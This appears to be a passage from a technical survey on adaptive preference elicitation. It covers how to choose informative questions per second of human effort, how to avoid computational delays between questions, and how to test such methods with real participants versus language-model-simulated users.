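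### Information per second

Another approach is to measure how many seconds each type of question takes to answer and choose the type that provides the most bits of information per second. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues did this for a program that learns which words have a positive or negative meaning. A person can label one word, pick the most positive word in a list and label it, or rank the whole list and mark where the positive words end.

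The researchers timed crowdworkers on the two list tasks, using 83 people's answers for picking and 63 people's for ranking after the attention checks. With n words in the list, the average times were roughly

seconds to pick and label = 4.01 + 0.63 × n

seconds to rank = −0.32 + 4.41 × n

Each extra word in the list therefore adds less than a second when people pick and more than four seconds when they rank. The next table combines these times with the number of questions the program needed to reach 75% accuracy. The answers in that part of the experiment came from simulated annotators based on earlier ratings by real people.

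| Question | Time per question | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Pick from four words and label | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four words | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 min |

Ranking needs fewer than half as many questions as picking but takes slightly longer overall, so counting only questions greatly overstates its advantage. With longer lists, ranking did better than picking, and ranking ten words at a time gave the best rate. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report that choosing the type of question by its rate cut learning time by more than 57% compared with using labels alone.

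The same calculation can favour simple questions on the letting site. Ranking flats A, B and E provides 0.32 bits, and choosing between A and B provides 0.28. If each description takes five seconds to read, the ranking provides 0.021 bits per second and the choice 0.028, so the site should ask for the choice.

Response time is an imperfect measure of effort, though. Ranking ten words takes about 44 seconds of close attention, and someone who can do it once may not want to do it 50 times. Each crowdworker answered only 20 questions of each type, while the simulations assume the same speed and care over hundreds. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may violate their assumption that each answer is independent of the ones before it. Knowing the rate in bits per second also isn't enough to decide when to stop asking questions. The designer still has to choose the lowest rate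 that makes a question worth the person's time.

### Stopping at a fraction of the first gain

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers a person's values from survey answers and uses them to adapt a language model to that person. The system asks the question expected to reveal the most about the person's answers to other questions, and stops when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the first question's score. This rule avoids assigning a penalty to each question. The researchers fit the fraction on a separate group of respondents.

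In the earlier example, a fraction of 0.4 sets the threshold at 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.11 bits, so the site asks three questions, just as it did with a cost of 0.10. The two rules differ when all the questions are weaker, because the fraction rule ignores whether the questions are worth a person's time. If the gains were half as large (0.14, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04), the fraction rule would still ask three questions. With a cost of 0.10, the first question's gain would exceed the cost by 0.04, the second's would equal it, and the site would not ask the third.

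Xu and colleagues tested the system on recorded answers from 848 American and British participants in the World Values Survey. For each person, the system could ask up to ten of about 131 questions, and it predicted answers it had not seen. One well-chosen question improved these predictions 44% as much as knowing all of the person's recorded answers would, and two improved them 70% as much. The system stopped after 8.1 questions on average, when it had achieved 93.5% of that full improvement. Asking all ten made no significant difference.

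Most of the saving came from choosing good questions and limiting them to ten. The stopping rule saved about two questions per person. Still, the system stopped at a better point than a standard adaptive test, which ends once its estimate of the person is precise enough. The standard test stopped after 6.7 questions, with only 31% of the improvement.

On a second survey, which covered people's opinions and beliefs about the world, the system stopped after roughly eight of 33 questions, having achieved 62.5% of the improvement. It stops when questions become much less useful than the first one, which can happen long before it has a good model of the person.

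No one answered a shortened questionnaire in these tests. The system revealed answers one at a time from surveys that people had already completed, and in a third test, about food, simulated users gave the answers. Replaying recorded answers is a reasonable way to check how much information eight questions provide. But those people had answered the full survey, so the replay can't show whether they would have answered more carefully, or been more willing to answer at all, if they had known there would be only eight questions.

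## Computing the next question without a wait

Even a session of eight questions feels long if people wait half a minute for each one. A fixed questionnaire can load all its questions at the start, but an active system needs the latest answer before it can choose the next question. An active method that needs fewer questions can therefore take longer than a random questionnaire.

### Where the time goes

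After each answer, the system has to update its belief, score the candidate queries and produce whatever it will show the person.

Updating took two multiplications when there were only two kinds of renter. But a site with 16 features and ten possible values for each weight would have 10 quadrillion combinations to update. Many systems therefore work with a sample of plausible weights. A common way to draw one, the Metropolis algorithm, starts from one set of weights and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It accepts or rejects the change depending on how well the new weights fit the answers so far. Each step starts where the last one ended, so the work is hard to split among several processors.

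The time for scoring depends on the number of possible pairs. With n options there are n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs. Guo and Sanner (2010), in *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*, reduce this number by considering only pairs that include the option that currently looks best:

| Options | All pairs | Pairs with the current best option |
|---|---|---|
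| 25 hospital policies | 300 | 24 |
| 120 computers | 7,140 | 119 |
| 506 entries in a housing dataset | 127,765 | 505 |
| 1 million products | About 500 billion | 999,999 |

The hospital policies come from the trial by Johnston and colleagues, and the computers and housing data come from Guo and Sanner's experiments. For catalogues with millions of items, *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* describes even the times in the last column as too long for real-time use. Its method improves a query step by step instead of scoring every candidate.

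Producing the options can take longer still, because a robot may have to compute two motions, whereas a letting site only has to load two descriptions. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues left the robot arm out of their final comparison because computing the best motions for it would have taken too long.

Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, timed a system that built every pair of motions from scratch. Generating a query took an average of 36 seconds for a simulated car, 46 for a robot that tosses objects, 69 for a lunar lander and 146 for a swimming robot. The system could not produce queries for a robot arm in a reasonable time. At 36 seconds per query, 60 questions about driving would mean 36 minutes of waiting.

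### How long people will wait

Guo and Sanner argue that people will probably not find a system useful if it takes more than a few seconds to propose a query. They offer this as a design principle and did not measure it, since their experiments used simulated users. In *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, Toubia, Simester and colleagues similarly describe online survey respondents as impatient. The most direct evidence is a remark by Biyik, Anari and Sadigh that participants in an earlier robot study had raised concerns about its speed.

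People dislike long waits, but this evidence doesn't show how long is too long or whether waiting makes their answers worse. A pause might break people's concentration or give them a rest. A site with precomputed questions could find out by adding random pauses of 0, 2, 5 or 15 seconds and comparing how many people leave and how consistently the others answer.

### Solving every branch in advance

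A lookup table removes the wait completely. Johnston and colleagues used one for the max-min method, which always chooses the same next question after the same answers. The researchers could therefore compute every question before the trial began. Participants could choose either option or say they were indifferent, so there were 3 possible histories before the second question, 9 before the third and 19,683 before the tenth. Apart from the first question, the table needed

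3 + 9 + 27 + … + 3⁹ = 29,523 solutions

The table also made the comparison with random questions fairer, because neither method kept people waiting.

A participant in a ten-question session uses only nine of these entries. The 250 people whom Johnston and colleagues recruited could have used at most 2,250 of them, so more than nine-tenths of the table went unused.

A lookup table gives people exactly the questions that a live computation would have chosen, so no information is lost. But the options, the initial belief and the error budget must all stay fixed. If a letting site adds a flat, it may have to recompute every entry.

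The table also grows too fast for long sessions. If each solution took one second, a single computer would finish the table for ten questions in about eight hours, but the table for twenty would need about 1.7 billion solutions and take 55 years. Without the indifference option, ten questions would need 1,022 solutions and twenty would need about 1 million. A site could store only the first few questions and compute the rest live. Even with three possible answers, questions two to six need just 363 solutions.

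### Searching a fixed pool

A robot can move in too many ways for a system to list every pair of motions, so Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 random pairs in advance and chose their queries from this pool. During a session, the system only has to update its belief and score the pairs.

Scoring 500,000 pairs against 1,000 sampled sets of weights, with two possible answers each, means calculating a billion probabilities after every answer. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, who used a pool and sample of these sizes, considered this too slow. But a modern graphics processor can do a billion simple calculations in well under a second, so better software might remove much of the delay.

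A smaller pool would also help. If a system draws 5,000 pairs at random, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them is among the best 0.1% of all pairs. The system will probably miss the very best pair, but it has to score only a hundredth as many pairs as it would with a pool of 500,000.

The content of the pool may matter more than its size, because searching more thoroughly won't help if the pool contains no sensible comparison. Both robot studies used pools of random motions, and the CRED study found that people had trouble interpreting random paths.

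### Choosing several questions at once

Another way to save time is to search the pool less often. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, proposed selecting a whole batch of questions at once. In the 2024 version, the system takes these steps:

1. It samples 1,000 sets of weights from the current belief.
2. It scores all 500,000 pairs and keeps the 200 with the highest expected information gain.
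3. It chooses ten of these that differ from one another.
4. It asks all ten questions and then updates its belief.

Simply taking the ten highest-scoring pairs would often produce ten versions of the same question. But there are 22 quadrillion ways to choose ten pairs from 200, so the system can't compare them all either. The method that worked best in most of the simulations uses a determinantal point process, a formula that rewards variety. In its simplest form, it gives a batch of two queries the score

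(gain₁ × gain₂)² × (1 − similarity²)

where similarity is 1 for identical queries and close to 0 for very different ones. Suppose two queries are each worth 0.28 bits but have a similarity of 0.95. Replacing one of them with a query that is worth only 0.20 bits but has a similarity of 0.3 to the other makes the score almost five times higher. The system builds the batch by repeatedly adding the query that raises the score most.

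Biyik, Anari and Sadigh report that their batch methods take 2.9 to 3.7 seconds per query on average, which is the time for a batch of ten divided by ten. A participant would answer ten questions without a wait, then wait about half a minute for the next ten. Single queries took 36 to 146 seconds, but that method also built each query from scratch, while the batch methods searched a pool of queries. The researchers acknowledge that this difference may bias the comparison, but argue that batches would be faster anyway because the system scores the pool only once for every ten questions.

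The drawback is that no answer can influence the other questions in its batch. Suppose the letting site only has to learn the trade-off between rent and location, and the renter never makes mistakes. Each answer then shows whether the weight on cheapness is above or below a certain value. If the site chooses ten questions one at a time, each can halve the remaining range, so together they can distinguish 1,024 intervals. Ten questions chosen in one batch can distinguish only 11. Two batches of five can distinguish 36, and five batches of two can distinguish 243.

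This is an extreme case. If the ten questions concern unrelated trade-offs, the site loses nothing by choosing them together. Batches are therefore least harmful early in a session, when the system knows little about any feature. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh nevertheless suggest starting with small batches and making them larger over time, because the first questions are the most informative.

Batches also let several people who are teaching a system the same thing answer different questions at the same time. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses batches so that the learning algorithm doesn't have to stop after every step and wait for a person. Neither advantage helps a renter who is searching alone for a flat.

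### Simpler beliefs

A system can also speed up the update by storing its belief in a simpler form. Guo and Sanner keep only a mean and a variance for each weight. The exact belief becomes more complicated with every answer, so after each update they replace it with separate bell curves that have approximately the same means and variances. They adapted the formulas from TrueSkill, a method for ranking players.

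Using a separate bell curve for each weight discards any correlation between them. Suppose the weights on cheapness and closeness both start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with no correlation. The renter then picks flat A over flat B, and the site treats the answer as certain to be correct, so cheapness must have the higher weight. The new means are 0.56 for cheapness and −0.56 for closeness, and both variances fall to 0.68. The weights also now have a correlation of 0.47, which separate bell curves can't represent. Without that correlation, the site still assigns a 17% probability to closeness having the higher weight, which the answer ruled out.

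For the same reason, these beliefs can't represent a general tendency, such as people who want detailed explanations also wanting worked examples.

In Guo and Sanner's simulations, faster computation seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. Their best method was about as accurate as the most accurate slower ones, even though the simulated users followed a different choice model from the one the system assumed. Restricting the search to pairs that included the current best option also made very little difference.

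Toubia and colleagues use a set-based method instead. With three features, the weights that remain possible form a flat-sided solid (a polyhedron), and each answer cuts a piece off. To choose a question, the method finds a central point in the solid, fits an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around it, and looks for a question that cuts across the ellipsoid's longest axis, the direction in which the weights are most uncertain. In a 2002 version of the paper, Toubia, Simester and Hauser report that the method adapts each question with no noticeable delay, even on the computers of the time.

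That version mainly concerns ratings of how much people prefer one product to another. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, by the same three researchers, extended the approach to choices. Like other set-based methods, the polyhedral method attaches no probabilities to the remaining weights. In simulations, it did better than existing methods in some situations but not others.

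A faster update can also leave time for better planning. *Preference Construction* (2025) approximates the belief with a simpler distribution and then searches possible sequences of future questions, instead of looking only one question ahead. The tests were computational, so they don't show whether people would notice the benefit.

### Training a network to choose

Most of the computing can also happen before the first user arrives. In *PABBO*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to choose pairs directly, with the aim of finding a person's favourite option rather than estimating their preference weights.

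The network is trained on simulated users, each represented by a function that scores every option. At each step, it chooses a pair of options, receives the user's answer and gets a reward equal to the highest score among the options shown so far. The rewards are summed over the session, so the network learns to ask questions that lead to better options later. With a real user, it scores the candidate pairs using all the answers so far, without a separate belief update.

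On five test problems, the network was on average 12 times faster than the fastest standard method, and it was always the best or second best at finding the highest-scoring option. It came second and third on two datasets of human preferences, one about sweets and one about sushi. But these datasets combined many people's opinions, so they don't test how well the network learns what one person likes.

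Training took between 10 and 29 hours on up to five graphics processors for problems with one to four features. Each network handles a fixed number of features, so a letting site that added parking as a feature would have to train a new one. The network can also do poorly on unfamiliar problems. On one with six features and many local peaks, it did worse than most of the standard methods, probably because the training data contained little like it.

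A more serious problem for real people is that the invented users never made mistakes, so a renter who contradicts themselves produces a history unlike any in the network's training data. Zhang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for a human making the comparisons, and suggest adding a model of the user.

A system can also use a trained network for only part of the work. In VISTA, Xu and colleagues use one to update the belief, but the system still calculates a score for each remaining question.

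### Computing while the person reads

While the renter is reading about flats A and B, the site could be preparing its next question. There are only two possible answers, so it can update its belief and choose a next question for each, then show the right one as soon as the renter answers.

This amounts to computing a lookup table one step at a time. In a session like Johnston and colleagues', with ten questions and three possible answers to each, every person would require 27 solutions after the first question. With fewer than about 1,000 participants, that is less computation than the full table requires. The options can also change from one person to the next.

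If each possible answer has its own processor, the wait is the computing time minus the time the person takes to answer. In the study of game-controller vibrations from the previous section, people took 19 seconds per question. At that pace, the simulated car's 36-second computation would leave a wait of 17 seconds. Any method that computes a question in less than 19 seconds would leave no wait.

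With only one processor, the site could start with the more likely answer, but this rarely helps much because the answers to informative questions tend to be hard to predict.

Unlike a batch, computing ahead keeps all the information from earlier answers. It takes two or three times as much computing, at least half of which the site throws away. It also requires a short list of possible answers. A slider with 101 positions has too many, and so does a system that uses exact response times. The site could instead divide response times into fast and slow, so an A-or-B question would have four cases to prepare for.

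### When a language model writes the question

Open-ended conversation is the hardest case because nobody can list in advance every answer a person might give in their own words. The language model has to read the latest answer before it can write a suitable follow-up, and the person has to wait while it does both.

In their 2023 study of generative elicitation, Li and colleagues subtracted the model's response time from their measurements. Their curves therefore show how much GPT-4 learned per minute of the person's own time, not per minute of total time. The subtraction made some curves end before the five-minute mark, so the researchers extended the last value to that point.

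Excluding the time the model takes to write questions is a sensible way to measure human effort, but it makes the method look faster than it would feel. Suppose a renter takes 20 seconds to answer each question and the model takes 5 seconds to write the next one. The renter would answer 12 questions in five minutes, but the adjusted measure would put the number at 15. Ready-made examples and written paragraphs don't have this delay, so excluding it favours the model's questions in comparisons with them.

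The delay depends on the model, the length of the conversation and whether the model reasons before it writes. A measurement from 2023 is therefore a poor guide to a current system, and designers have to time the system they plan to use. The slowest responses matter as well as the average, because a single long wait may make someone leave.

When the number of possible questions is limited, the model can write them all in advance. Handa and colleagues' news recommender had 990 possible questions, so GPT-4 could have worded every one before the first participant arrived. For open questions, the site could show a prepared A-or-B question while the model writes a follow-up to the last answer. The follow-up would come one question late, which might make the conversation feel disjointed.

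### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Wait after an answer | Preparation | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | None | 29,523 solutions for ten three-answer questions | Long sessions and changing options |
| Fixed pool | Time to update the belief and score the pool | Generating the pool | Better queries outside the pool |
| Batches of ten | None within a batch, then about 30 seconds in the robot tasks | Generating the pool | Influence of each answer on the rest of its batch |
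| Separate bell curves | Designed to stay within a few seconds | Almost none | Relationships between weights |
| Polyhedral method | Not noticeable, according to its developers | Almost none | Differences in probability among the remaining weights |
| Trained network | One-twelfth of the fastest standard method's, on average | 10 to 29 hours of training | Reliability with unfamiliar users |
| Computing ahead | None, if computing takes less time than answering | None | No information, but most or half of the computing goes to waste |

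For a letting site that asks A-or-B questions, computing ahead is the best place to start, because it doesn't change which questions people get. If people still have to wait, the site can restrict the search to pairs that include the current best flat, and simplify the belief only if that isn't enough. A robot system also needs a pool of motions that make sense to people. Batches are worth considering when computing takes much longer than answering, or when several people with the same preferences can answer at once.

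## Testing a method on real participants

Even when a letting site can choose its questions without delay, its designer has to check that it learns what renters want. With simulated users, the designer can compare the site's estimate with the true weights, but a real renter's true weights are unknown. Asking renters to state their weights doesn't help much, because people's own rankings of features can predict their choices poorly. Researchers therefore have to measure something else.

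### Substitutes for the true weights

One option is to hold back some of the participants' choices from the system and count how many it predicts correctly. Li and colleagues did this with choices about articles, stolen bread and email addresses. The result depends heavily on which choices the researchers hold back. Suppose three-quarters of the test pairs are as easy as flats C and D, and every method predicts them all correctly. A method that raises accuracy on the hard pairs from 60% to 80% then raises total accuracy only from 90% to 95%.

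People's inconsistency also limits the score. If a renter gives their usual answer 86% of the time, a system that knows every usual answer will be right only 86% of the time. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated this limit in an experiment where 530 people talked to four AI models, then rated and ranked them. People ranked their highest-rated model first only 68.8% of the time. In that setting, a system that predicted 65% of people's favourites would be doing very well.

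Held-out choices that look like the training questions have another weakness. A renter who reads only the rents will do so in both, and the site will predict their answers well without learning where they would like to live. The test should therefore resemble a real decision. Toubia and colleagues gave 330 people $100 to spend on one of five laptop bags, and people kept the change. In *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) asked 2,255 wine enthusiasts two sets of 12 questions. Each set used a different method to choose its first ten questions, and the last two were random test questions. Participants then ranked six cases of wine on a page that looked different from the earlier questions. Most participants had a 1 in 200 chance of winning a case. Even with the best way of estimating their weights, the predicted rankings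 had an average correlation of only 0.41 with their actual rankings.

A designer can also let two methods each recommend a flat and ask the renter which flat they prefer. This measures what matters to the renter and requires no estimate of their weights. But it yields only one answer per person and can't show whether either flat is any good. If one method recommends the renter's 20th choice out of 25 and the other their 22nd, the first method wins. A complete ranking would show how good each flat is for the renter, but would take a long time to collect. Johnston and colleagues describe an earlier study that asked 40 people for their preferences over 100 apartments.

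Merker and colleagues, Tung and colleagues, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead told participants what to want, so that they could compare what the system learned with a known answer. Such a test can reveal small differences between methods, but participants only have to apply preferences they were given. Some of their errors may come from forgetting the instructions, which would not happen with their own preferences.

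Satisfaction ratings are the easiest measure to collect and the right way to find out whether people found the questions tiring, but they are a poor way to tell whether the system learned anything. In the study by Li and colleagues, people who had written a paragraph about their reading preferences rated its coverage 5.3 out of 7 on average, but 3.9 after they had seen the test articles. For the paragraphs about stolen bread, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. A site should therefore wait until renters have looked at some flats before asking how well it understood them.

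Ratings can also depend on things they aren't meant to measure, such as length. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, every extra 100 characters in a model's first response raised its odds of being the favourite by 57%. A method that presents its flat with a longer description may therefore win for that reason alone. Observing behaviour can't simply replace asking for ratings. Participants' ratings and the amount they said they would pay pointed to the same favourite in 72% of cases, but their stated preferences matched their behaviour, such as which model they spoke to first, in only 30% to 39% of cases. With four models, chance would produce about 25%.

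### Ten robust questions against ten random ones

Johnston and colleagues ran a trial of the max-min method, which Vayanos and colleagues had tried only on simulated users. The trial ended with a choice between two recommendations.

The options were 25 policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients get a bed in intensive care. Each policy scores patients by their age and how long they have waited. The researchers generated the policies at random and simulated their results with British data from April to July 2020. Participants saw 14 results for each policy: the life-years saved, the overall survival rate, and the chances of getting a bed and of surviving for each of six age groups. The algorithm also used two measures of inequality between the age groups, which are hard to interpret, so the researchers hid them from participants.

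The researchers recruited 250 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid them $2.50 each. Participants imagined that they worked in a hospital in May 2020 and were helping to write its guidelines. Each session went as follows:

1. The participant answered ten questions, either all chosen by the max-min method or all drawn at random. Chance decided which set came first.
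2. They solved three unrelated puzzles.
3. They answered the other ten questions.
4. The system worked out one recommendation from each set of answers, and the participant chose between them without knowing which was which.

Because every person tried both methods, differences between people could not favour either one. The drawback is carry-over: the first set of questions can affect answers to the second. People may learn the layout, get tired or settle on a rule such as "save the most life-years". Random order gives each method the same share of first and second places, so the effects of ordinary practice and fatigue even out. Random order doesn't help if one method affects the other more than the reverse. For example, the max-min questions might make people think harder about trade-offs. Random questions asked afterwards would then get better answers than they would have alone, and the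 two methods would look more alike than they are.

The puzzles were supposed to reduce carry-over by taking people's minds off the policies. In one, people work out the price of a ball, given that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. A puzzle like this may help people forget their last few answers, but it can't make them forget a rule they have just worked out.

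The puzzles also served as an attention check. Participants typed their answers, and the researchers removed anyone who wrote nonsense, though wrong answers were fine. They also removed:

- repeat attempts by people who took the survey more than once
- people who spent less than 15 seconds on the first question or less than 3 seconds on average on the rest
- one person who took over an hour, when nobody else needed more than 40 minutes
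- people who received the same policy from both methods and still claimed to prefer one copy

This left 193 people. The researchers chose the time limits after looking at the data, which can let researchers pick whichever limits give the best result. But the result was still significant with limits of 30 and 5 seconds. Limits stricter than these left too few people to draw any conclusion.

Exclusions are also less likely to bias this trial than a study that gives each person only one method, because removing a person removed their answers to both methods. When each person uses only one method, if a tiring method makes more people fail the attention checks, only its most patient users remain, and it looks better than it is.

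### What the 21% means

In the final question, 38 people had no preference, in some cases because both methods had recommended the same policy. Among the other 155, 33 more people chose the max-min method's policy than the one based on random questions:

| Final choice | People | Share of those with a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from the max-min questions | 94 | 61% |
| Policy from the random questions | 61 | 39% |

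Johnston and colleagues summarise this as a 21% advantage (33 divided by 155). The figure is a gap of 21 percentage points between two groups of people, not a 21% improvement in the recommendations or in the accuracy of the predictions.

If people had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would happen in about 1 in 100 trials. The 95% confidence interval for the winning share is about 53% to 68%, so the method probably does better than random questions, but its lead could be small. However, mistakes in answering the final question make the lead look smaller than it is. If those answers were only 86% reliable, like the answers to the controversial kidney pairs, a true split of 65% to 35% would look like 61% to 39%.

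The researchers also compared the policies by the utility each method could guarantee, which averaged 0.60 for the max-min questions and 0.52 for the random ones. The participants' own choice is better evidence because it didn't depend on the method's assumptions.

The order of the questions could have produced the result, but the 94 people who started with the max-min questions did not differ significantly from the 99 who started with the random ones. This is only limited evidence against an order effect, because a check of this size would miss a difference of 10 percentage points about three times in four.

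The position of the policies on the screen was supposed to be random, but the max-min policy appeared on the left for 117 people and on the right for 76. Fair coin tosses would give such an uneven split less than once in 200 trials. The researchers found no significant effect of position, and a preference for the left can't explain the whole result. If people had no preference between the policies but chose the left one 60% of the time, the max-min policy would have won 52% of the choices, and it won 61%. Showing it on each side equally often would have removed the doubt about position.

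### Crowd workers in the role of hospital staff

Each question shows two policies with 14 results each, or 28 numbers. Participants took 6.5 minutes on average for all 21 questions and the puzzles, which leaves less than 19 seconds per question. Most probably looked at only a few of the numbers. The 3-second limit screens out people who click without reading, but not those who read one line and ignore the rest.

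Of the 193 participants, 128 answered the max-min questions with a sequence that nobody else gave. Johnston and colleagues take this as a sign that people's preferences differ and that no single policy would suit everyone, but careless answers could produce the same pattern. Ten questions with three possible answers each allow 59,049 sequences, so 193 people clicking at random would hardly ever match. The final choice is better evidence that people meant their answers, because random clicking would have produced a tie.

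The trial did not include a policy recommended without any questions. If a single compromise would have pleased most people, ten good questions may add little. The trial also used the same max-min rule to make recommendations from both sets of answers, so it compares ways of choosing questions, not complete systems. Random questions combined with a less cautious rule might have done better.

None of the participants was going to allocate a bed or need one. They were mostly young, white and male, and 49% said that they worked in healthcare, which is surprisingly high for an online group. Some may have said so because it suited the role. The researchers acknowledge that the intended users are healthcare professionals and that participants from outside healthcare may have lacked the knowledge to judge the policies. Doctors might read the numbers more carefully and contradict themselves less,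 or they might care about something that isn't among the 14 results. One trial with one set of policies can't show how well the method would work for flats, where people know the subject and have to live with the outcome.

### Language models in place of participants

Recruiting hundreds of people is slow and expensive, so many researchers ask a language model to play the user. Li and colleagues tested whether this would have reproduced the results from their 388 participants. They gave GPT-4 an invented persona and had it answer up to five questions. For articles, the persona was a short biography, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons. For email addresses, it was an exact pattern that a valid address must match. For the moral question about stealing bread, it was a moral theory, such as Kant's.

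The methods that worked better with personas also tended to work better with people for articles and email addresses, but not for stolen bread. The researchers suggest that one persona may not capture the subtleties of moral reasoning. The personas may also be unrealistic, since few people consult a moral theory before deciding whether a hungry person may steal. Each comparison involved only a handful of methods, so even the agreement on articles and email addresses is weak evidence.

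Kirk and colleagues ran a much larger test in which GPT-4o simulated each participant. The participants came from 52 countries and had described their values and preferences two years earlier. In the new experiment, they talked to four anonymous models about four subjects. GPT-4o then played each person, using their profile, and ranked the four models after either reading the person's real conversations or holding its own.

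| Source of the prediction | Identified the person's favourite model |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| Simulated twin, own conversations | 32.3% |
| Simulated twin, the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% |

The twins did far better for the group as a whole. The models' overall scores from simulated rankings had a correlation of at least 0.98 with their scores from human rankings, though a high correlation is weaker evidence with only four models. The twins that read the real conversations put the top two models in the wrong order, but they could still tell which models people liked and which they didn't.

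However, a preference elicitation system has to get each person's preferences right. Suppose half of the renters on a letting site want low rent and half want a central location. A simulator that assigns these preferences by coin toss gets the average right but is wrong about roughly half of the renters. The simulator could show that a flat is popular, but not that the site's questions identify who wants it.

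The twins also behaved differently from people. After holding their own conversations, they ranked the model shown first as the best 45% of the time and the one shown last 7% of the time. People ranked no position best more than 29% of the time. Simulated users routinely flattered the assistant, which real users almost never did. They also resembled one another much more than real people do and avoided politically sensitive subjects that people brought up. A question that separates real renters well could look useless if all the simulated renters give the same answer.

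This was a simple simulation with a model from 2024, and Kirk and colleagues point out that better methods exist. But other comparisons suggest that the problem isn't limited to one model. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on tasks where an AI agent helps a user. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely vague or frustrated, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) changed only the language model that played the user, and the same agent's success rate varied by nearly nine percentage points.

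Some evidence does support using simulated users. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated and human ratings of AI assistants in 909 conversations about maths and writing. Simulators that had a profile of the user's background and writing style reached a correlation of 0.7 with the human ratings. But judging a maths tutor depends less on personal taste than choosing a flat does.

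Simulated users are therefore useful for finding bugs and for discarding methods that fail even when users cooperate. They also make it possible to run comparisons that would need too many people, but a ranking of two similar methods should be based on tests with real people. Chen and colleagues sensibly use simulations to compare many ways of giving feedback and a user study to capture effects that rule-based simulated users can't show.

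### A blinded study of 51 people

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) lets us compare the two kinds of evidence for one method, CUPID, which helps a person find the language model that suits them. Each time, the person sees answers from two models and picks the better one, and CUPID updates its estimate of what they value. It also tries to stay within a budget.

In the main simulation, a language model played 20 users with fixed requirements, such as a maximum price or the ability to process images. CUPID always found a model that met the requirements, but the other methods often did not. However, the simulated users decided by looking up each model's specifications, whereas people have to judge the answers.

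The human study ran CUPID and a rival method side by side. In each round, participants typed one request, saw two answers from each method's models, and picked the better answer in each pair without knowing which method was which. At the end, each method selected a model, and participants tried both models with new requests before rating them from 1 to 5.

With this design, neither method goes first, and both are tested on the same requests. But people have to read four answers per round, and what they notice in one pair can influence their choice in the other.

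| Rating of the final model | CUPID higher | Equal | Rival higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 22 | 12 | 17 |
| Keeping to the budget | 30 | 15 | 6 |

The difference in budget ratings was clearly significant but not surprising, because the rival system did not factor in costs and participants saw how much each system had spent before they rated it. The dollar amounts would have been better evidence than participants' ratings.

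The study found no significant difference in quality (p = 0.496), but it is too small to establish Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that CUPID saves money while keeping quality comparable. Of the 39 people who rated one model higher, 56% favoured CUPID's, with a confidence interval from about 41% to 71%, so CUPID's models could be clearly better or somewhat worse.

The researchers also argue that CUPID helps most when people can't say what they want. Among 15 people who followed their own taste in text, ten rated CUPID's model higher and two lower. Among 14 who received explicit requirements, five rated it higher and eight lower. The pattern is plausible, but the difference in quality was not significant in any of the study's four groups, the smallest of which had ten people.

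Participants were unpaid volunteers from professional and academic networks, and those in the text study were 22 years old on average. Such volunteers may want to please the researchers. Hiding which system was which protects well against this, because participants can't tell which one to favour.

### What a small sample can detect

Suppose a study ends with one choice between two recommendations, as the COVID-19 trial did. The table shows roughly how many participants who prefer one of the two the study needs to have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

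| True share who prefer the better method's recommendation | People needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

With 12 participants, at least ten must choose the same method for the preference to be statistically significant. Even if 70% of all users prefer that method, this happens only a quarter of the time, so "no significant difference" in such a study is very weak evidence that users have no preference.

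Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. If 60% of people prefer a method and researchers ask 30 people, the result is significant only if at least 21 of them (70%) choose it. Every significant result in favour of the method therefore overstates its support by at least ten percentage points. Readers who see only the significant results will think the method is better than it is.

More precise measurements can make up for a small number of participants. If a study scores how closely the learned weights match a known answer, and the average improvement is as large as its standard deviation between people, ten participants are usually enough. If a study scores predictions of held-out choices, more test questions make each person's score more precise. For someone whose choices a system predicts 80% of the time, the standard error is 20 percentage points with four test questions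 and less than 6 with 50. But extra questions add information only about the people who answer them, so 50 answers from each of ten students are not equivalent to a sample of 500 people.

For readers to check all of this, a report should give the number of people at every stage, including those who left early, and the reason for each exclusion. Researchers should set the exclusion rules before they see the data, in a public plan like the one Li and colleagues registered for their experiments, and report the main result with and without the excluded people. They should also publish the raw counts, because "94 against 61, with 38 undecided" is harder to misread than "21% better".

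A study of active queries should include random questions, to show what the selection added, and a recommendation made without any questions, to show what the answers contributed. It should repeat a few test questions to measure how consistent people are, since 70% accuracy is poor if people give the same answer both times in 95% of cases but excellent if they do so in 72%. It should also report the total time per person, including waiting.
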